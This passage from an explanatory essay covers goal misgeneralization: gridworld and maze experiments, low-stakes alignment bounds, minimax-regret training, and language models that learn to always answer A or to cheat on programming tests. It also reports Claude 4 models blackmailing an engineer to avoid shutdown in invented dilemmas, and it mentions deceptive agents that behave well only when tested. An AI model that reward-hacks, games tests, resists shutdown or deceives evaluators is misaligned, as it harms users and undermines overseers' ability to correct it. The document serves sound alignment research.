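As the tree-chopping world showed earlier, the deployment distribution also depends on what the agent does. Shah and colleagues ran the agent in 256 copies of the world at once and never reset them. Write n for the number of trees left. When n is below ten, the probability that a new tree appears at each step is

$$\max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

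This is about 0.29 with nine trees left, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. An agent that chops every tree may therefore wait a very long time for the next one.

The agent's worlds were full of trees at first and mostly empty once it became good at chopping. It eventually learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained, and its worlds then usually held between six and nine. Worlds sampled at any one of these stages would not have been representative of the next.

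The same problem arises when developers optimize a reward model. *STARC* points out that a test set can only show that the reward is accurate on its own data, but optimizing the reward inevitably changes the distribution. A developer who checks a reward before training has to guess which states the trained agent will reach. Checking it after training, by running the agent in a realistic simulation, removes much of the guesswork. But if the developer finds an error and retrains the agent, the new agent may reach different states, so the developer has to sample again.

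A simulation can also mislead if the agent recognizes it as a test, since a deceptive agent could behave well during the test and badly after deployment.

### Feedback during deployment

Developers don't need to predict the deployment distribution if they keep training the system while people use it. They sample the states that arise, reward the system's behaviour there and update the system. Deployment states then become visited states, and the reward needs to be right on them only when training reaches them.

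Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* describes when this is good enough. A setting is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and mainly about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but new feedback corrects it before the total damage becomes large.

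Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before training on new data takes effect. The goal is to lose no more, compared with an aligned system, than a constant multiple of

$$\rho \, k \sqrt{T}$$

Because the square root grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as the system stays in use. With a delay of 100 decisions, and ignoring the constant, the bound is ρ after 10,000 decisions, which is too large to be useful. It falls to 0.1ρ after a million decisions and 0.01ρ after 100 million.

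Mathematicians can prove such a bound for convex problems, in which every local minimum of the loss is a global one. Neural networks don't meet that condition. Christiano expects them to behave similarly, partly because he knows of no experiments that contradict this, but he doesn't claim a proof.

The argument also assumes a perfect objective, so someone still has to judge correctly what the system does in deployment. Harm can build up if people don't understand the individual decisions. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in thousands of tiny pieces. Even there, things could get steadily worse if nobody could tell that each piece was harmful.

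The delay can also be long. OpenAI took several model releases to trace the goblins in its models' answers to the Nerdy reward. That delay was tolerable because the goblins did little damage.

In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can cause irreversible harm. *Low-stakes alignment* requires in particular that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives the example of a policy that quickly disables human control over its training. Even very good feedback is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe in that case, because the developers may have no chance to use it. Sampling before deployment doesn't solve this either, because 1,000 clean checks can't rule out an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

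The tree-chopping world can be either kind of setting, depending on the chance that a new tree appears once the world is empty. In the main experiment, that chance was one in a million at each step. The agent chopped down every tree but eventually recovered and learned to chop sustainably. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the chance to zero. The agent again chopped down every tree, and no later feedback could correct it because there was nothing left to chop.

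## How much does a reward correct on visited states tell us about behaviour in deployment?

When feedback in deployment would come too late, developers have to rely on what the policy learned from its training rewards. In several experiments, researchers gave a system correct feedback on the states it visited in training, then changed the situation to see whether it still did what they wanted. The results differed, sometimes under the same reward.

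### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues built a game called Monster Gridworld, a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five apples and five shields. The agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Collecting a shield earns no reward, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and one shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

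The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent does well there whether it always prefers shields or prefers them only when it needs them. In the longer test episodes, the agents often destroyed every monster. Agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting useless shields and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

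The result was stable. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, for at least three billion steps each, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight through 100 test episodes. The failure was partial, since the agents trained on 25-step episodes still ate apples and their behaviour fell somewhere between the two goals.

The reward program was the same for all three groups. It was right about the monster-free states that the short episodes seldom reached, so it had all-state correctness. The training record contained evidence against the unintended goal, because apples earned points and shields never did. But collecting shields raised the return by preventing losses, so the algorithm reinforced that behaviour. Episode length accounted for the difference between the groups, because it determined how often training reached states where shields were no longer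 useful.

### Following a misleading partner

Monster Gridworld was built to produce a failure, but the agent that follows its partner to the wrong coloured spheres came from a separate project, and Shah and colleagues found its failure "in the wild". This agent acts in a simulated 3D world, 32 metres square, with obstacles and five coloured spheres. The correct order for visiting the spheres changes from one episode to the next, and the agent can observe the rewards and penalties it has received. In training, the partner sometimes vanished at a random moment, so the agent also learned to remember the order after the partner had gone.

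The misleading partner stayed in the world throughout the test. Across 100 trials, the agent that followed it scored a large negative total, far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which lowered its score much less.

Penalties for wrong spheres were probably not new to the agent, since it sometimes had to find the order without help, but no partner had ever led it to a wrong sphere. A list of visited states that recorded only the agent's own moves would not have shown this gap, because the new element was the combination of a wrong sphere and a guide the agent relied on. A separate training objective, predicting the partner's position, may have added to the problem. It would have made the partner prominent in what the network learned, although nothing rewarded the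 agent for following. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

### When few levels tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains mathematically how such failures can survive training. The paper calls a level C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment, and all other levels are assumed to be non-distinguishing, as described earlier. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return.

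The paper's first theorem, which an earlier section illustrated with numbers, applies whenever α ≤ ε. Its proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy and is still near-optimal in training. On non-distinguishing levels, the policy pursues the proxy optimally, which by definition costs it nothing under the true goal. On C-distinguishing levels, it picks a way of pursuing the proxy that costs more than C. It can't lose more than 1 on any level, so

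$$\text{average loss in training} \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 \;=\; \alpha \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

while its average loss in deployment is more than βC.

With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, one training level in a thousand distinguishes the goals. A policy that fails on all of these levels loses at most 0.001 on average, a tenth of the tolerance. It could lose another 0.009 through ordinary mistakes and might still be accepted in training. A somewhat larger α doesn't remove the problem. If α were 0.05, a policy that pursued the proxy on only a fifth of the distinguishing levels would lose at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance.

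The training reward in this theorem is the true goal on every level, including the rare ones. So even a reward that is correct in every state doesn't guarantee good behaviour in deployment. But the theorem proves only that a bad policy lies within the tolerance. It leaves out inductive bias, so it doesn't show whether training would find that policy or a good one.

### Training against the worst levels

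The paper's second theorem concerns a different training objective. The regret of a policy on a level is the gap between the best possible return there and the policy's own return. Minimax expected regret looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the mixture of levels, Λ:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

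Here θ is a level and V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on that level. Lazzati and Metelli's criterion for choosing among possible rewards has the same form, but here the reward is known and the levels vary.

The theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of this minimum loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mixture of available levels. If policies can see which level they are on, some policy plays every level optimally, with zero regret, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one in deployment. With ε = 0.01, a policy that loses 0.5 on some level is not within ε of the minimum, however rare that level was in ordinary training, because the adversary would pick that level every time.

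The adversary has to look for high regret rather than low returns. In a maze where walls seal off the cheese, every policy scores zero. An adversary looking for low returns could keep choosing that maze, and the agent would learn nothing about the others.

The guarantee weakens if the agent can't tell which level it is on. Suppose cheese lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 0.5 whichever door hides the cheese, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. If the cheese is always behind the left door in deployment, the coin-tossing policy still has an expected regret of 0.5, although it satisfies the minimax criterion.

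### The maze experiments

The researchers tested both objectives in three grid games. They trained agents with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%, and measured the average return on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed mixture, required a surprisingly large share of distinguishing levels to score well on them in two of the games.

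| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

In both games, the reward for cheese was the same and 1% of levels distinguished the cheese from the alternative. The mouse learned to go for the cheese when the alternative was a dish but not when it was a corner. The games differ in other ways, but the result suggests that this kind of network learns a fixed location as a proxy more easily than a second object. Much longer training improved the results with the dish only slightly.

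The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to be doing badly and train on those more often. One of them, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by randomly editing stored ones. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods generalized well when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers used a program to compute the best possible return exactly, ACCEL generalized well in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

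Such a program exists only for simple games. The usual estimate of the best possible return is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level, which can be far too low. In keys and chests, where the agent seldom gets a high return on a distinguishing level by chance, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to amplify, and only a variant of ACCEL whose edits could create such levels succeeded.

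All of this assumes that the reward is reliable on the rare distinguishing levels, which is a stronger requirement than being correct on the states that ordinary training commonly visits. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this assumption and concedes that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. If they are, a method that concentrates training on those levels would also concentrate it on the errors.

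CoinRun shows how much the method depends on the reward. If the program rewards collecting the coin, an agent that runs past a moved coin has high regret, so the adversary would keep moving the coin until the agent learned to collect it. If the program rewards reaching the end of the level, the same agent has no regret, so regret would not lead the adversary to choose those levels.

### Measuring the pull of the network

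If the training levels are consistent with two goals, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent pursues. An agent rewarded only for reaching a red cross might generalize to red things or to crosses. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how agents generalize in such cases. They trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes, 12 of them on a single kind of object and 96 on one kind followed by another. An agent got +1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for every other move. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair.

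Nothing in training had determined these choices, but they were far from random. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, separately for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, in line with earlier findings about networks that process images in this way. Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training through the second.

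They explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises that object's value to a fixed target. The model divides the increase among the object's features according to their salience, meaning how readily the network learns them. In the simplest version, each feature's share is proportional to the square of its salience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shapes have salience 2, colours have salience 1, the target is 1 and all values start at zero. Four fifths of every increase then goes to the shape.

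| Training so far | Value of "cross" | Value of "red" | Value of "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

In the second stage, a black cross is already worth 0.80 because of its shape, so only 0.20 remains to be divided among its features, and black gets a fifth of that. Given a choice between a red diamond and a black diamond, the model predicts that the agent will tend to choose red, although its latest training rewarded it only for reaching something black. Brown and Young observed the same kind of inhibition in their agents, which valued the new feature of the second goal much less when the two goals shared a feature.

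A model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation. The study used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per sequence of goals. Still, the model can forecast which of several equally rewarded goals an agent will pursue, which an audit of the rewards can't do.

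### When the right answer is always A

Language models can fail in much the same way as the CoinRun agent. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models on 1,266 of them with reinforcement learning. The models earned reward for choosing the right option and for using the required format. The right answer was always option A in one version of the training set, and its position varied in the other. Every reward for an answer was correct in both versions, but in the first, always choosing A earned as much as solving the problems.

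On 135 new questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training on shuffled answers, but about 26% after training on the same questions with A always correct. Larger Qwen2.5 models remained highly accurate despite receiving the same reward on the same questions. Size alone didn't determine which models failed, and the timing and strength of the shift also varied between repeated runs.

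Some models could still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B was asked how much more one juice box cost than another. It correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, and then answered A. A language model judge found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of that model's test answers. A stricter check based only on the correct final number put the figure at 19%.

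The habit of choosing A also spread to subjects the training had not covered. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the share of A answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 27% to 77%. When Mishra and colleagues asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it picked killing in 84% of samples if that was option A and in none if it was option B.

Shuffling the answers and training for another 200 steps restored some models. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of the general-knowledge questions, and the model still picked killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A. A developer who tested such models only on the kind of problem used in the additional training could easily miss a habit that remained on other kinds. Mishra and colleagues caution that they studied one deliberately strong pattern, that their 50-question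 test was small, and that the career question was a single prompt.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In those experiments, the test questions differed visibly from the training questions. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a failure on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Each problem was a small programming task with a set of test cases, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test case only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for one particular input.

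The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, checked them by hand, and removed two or three cheats that their automatic judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They trained the model on these examples without the instruction to cheat, and it cheated more often than before. When they left the instruction in place during training, the same honest solutions made it cheat less.

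Their preferred explanation is that the examples taught reasoning as well as code. The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning in half of the examples, and expressed an intention to pass them in 32%. In one example, it considered working around the incorrect test before choosing the correct solution. Training without the instruction taught the model to think about passing the tests without being prompted, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts.

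Training on the same examples made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. All the models cheated more than they did when the instruction stayed in place during training. The researchers did not train on the code alone, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. They tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

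Readers disagreed about whether the training and test conditions matched. One commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out that filtering out every cheat before training, but not in the test, is a distribution shift. The labels were also perfect only as judgements of the code, so if the designers wanted the model not to think about cheating either, training reinforced something unwanted on visited states. Whether the feedback was correct therefore depends on whether a state includes the reasoning or only the final answer. The experiment used supervised training on filtered examples, so it applies to reinforcement learning only to the extent that a reward selects outputs in a similar way.

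### Right answers for better reasons

The AI company Anthropic found a similar effect in the opposite direction. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas, for example blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model always made the acceptable choice. This reduced the misbehaviour rate on three test scenarios only from 22% to 15%.

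They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as one to think carefully about the role of AI and stay within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The actions were acceptable in both datasets, but the new responses more often explained the ethical reasons for them. The best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%. The added instruction may have changed the responses in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

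A much smaller dataset did equally well, although it looked nothing like the test. In it, the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Training on the advice dataset also led to better results on a broader assessment than training on dilemmas like those in the test, which mostly fixed the behaviour it targeted.

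Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure mainly to a gap in training coverage. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with access to email and other systems. When they added descriptions of tools to the training chats, misbehaviour fell faster during reinforcement learning, even though the requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them.

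Before the chat stage, they also trained the model on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller class of model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

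### What the comparisons can establish

The most informative of these experiments keep the reward fixed and change one other thing. Longer training episodes prevented the failure in Monster Gridworld, so the failure depended on which states training covered. When different language models received the same rewards for the same questions, only some learned to choose A, so differences between the models must have mattered. Rewards that are correct on visited states can therefore lead to good or bad behaviour in deployment, and state coverage and the choice of model can determine which.

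Correct rewards are still informative about situations that were common in training. If the best return on every level is 1 and a policy's average return is within 0.01 of the best, the policy can't be failing completely on more than 1% of the training levels. A high score therefore rules out frequent serious failures on levels like those, provided the rewards were correct. If the reward is faulty, as in the boat race, a high score doesn't rule out such failures even on the training levels.

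We can't tell from the experiments how often correct feedback leads to a bad outcome in practice because, as Shah and colleagues say, many of the examples were designed to fail. The designers knew which feature to hold fixed in training and change in the test, whereas a developer releasing a product doesn't know which of the countless features fixed in training matter. Shah and colleagues propose measuring how often failures occur by changing such features one at a time in the test and counting how many of the changes make the system pursue the wrong goal.
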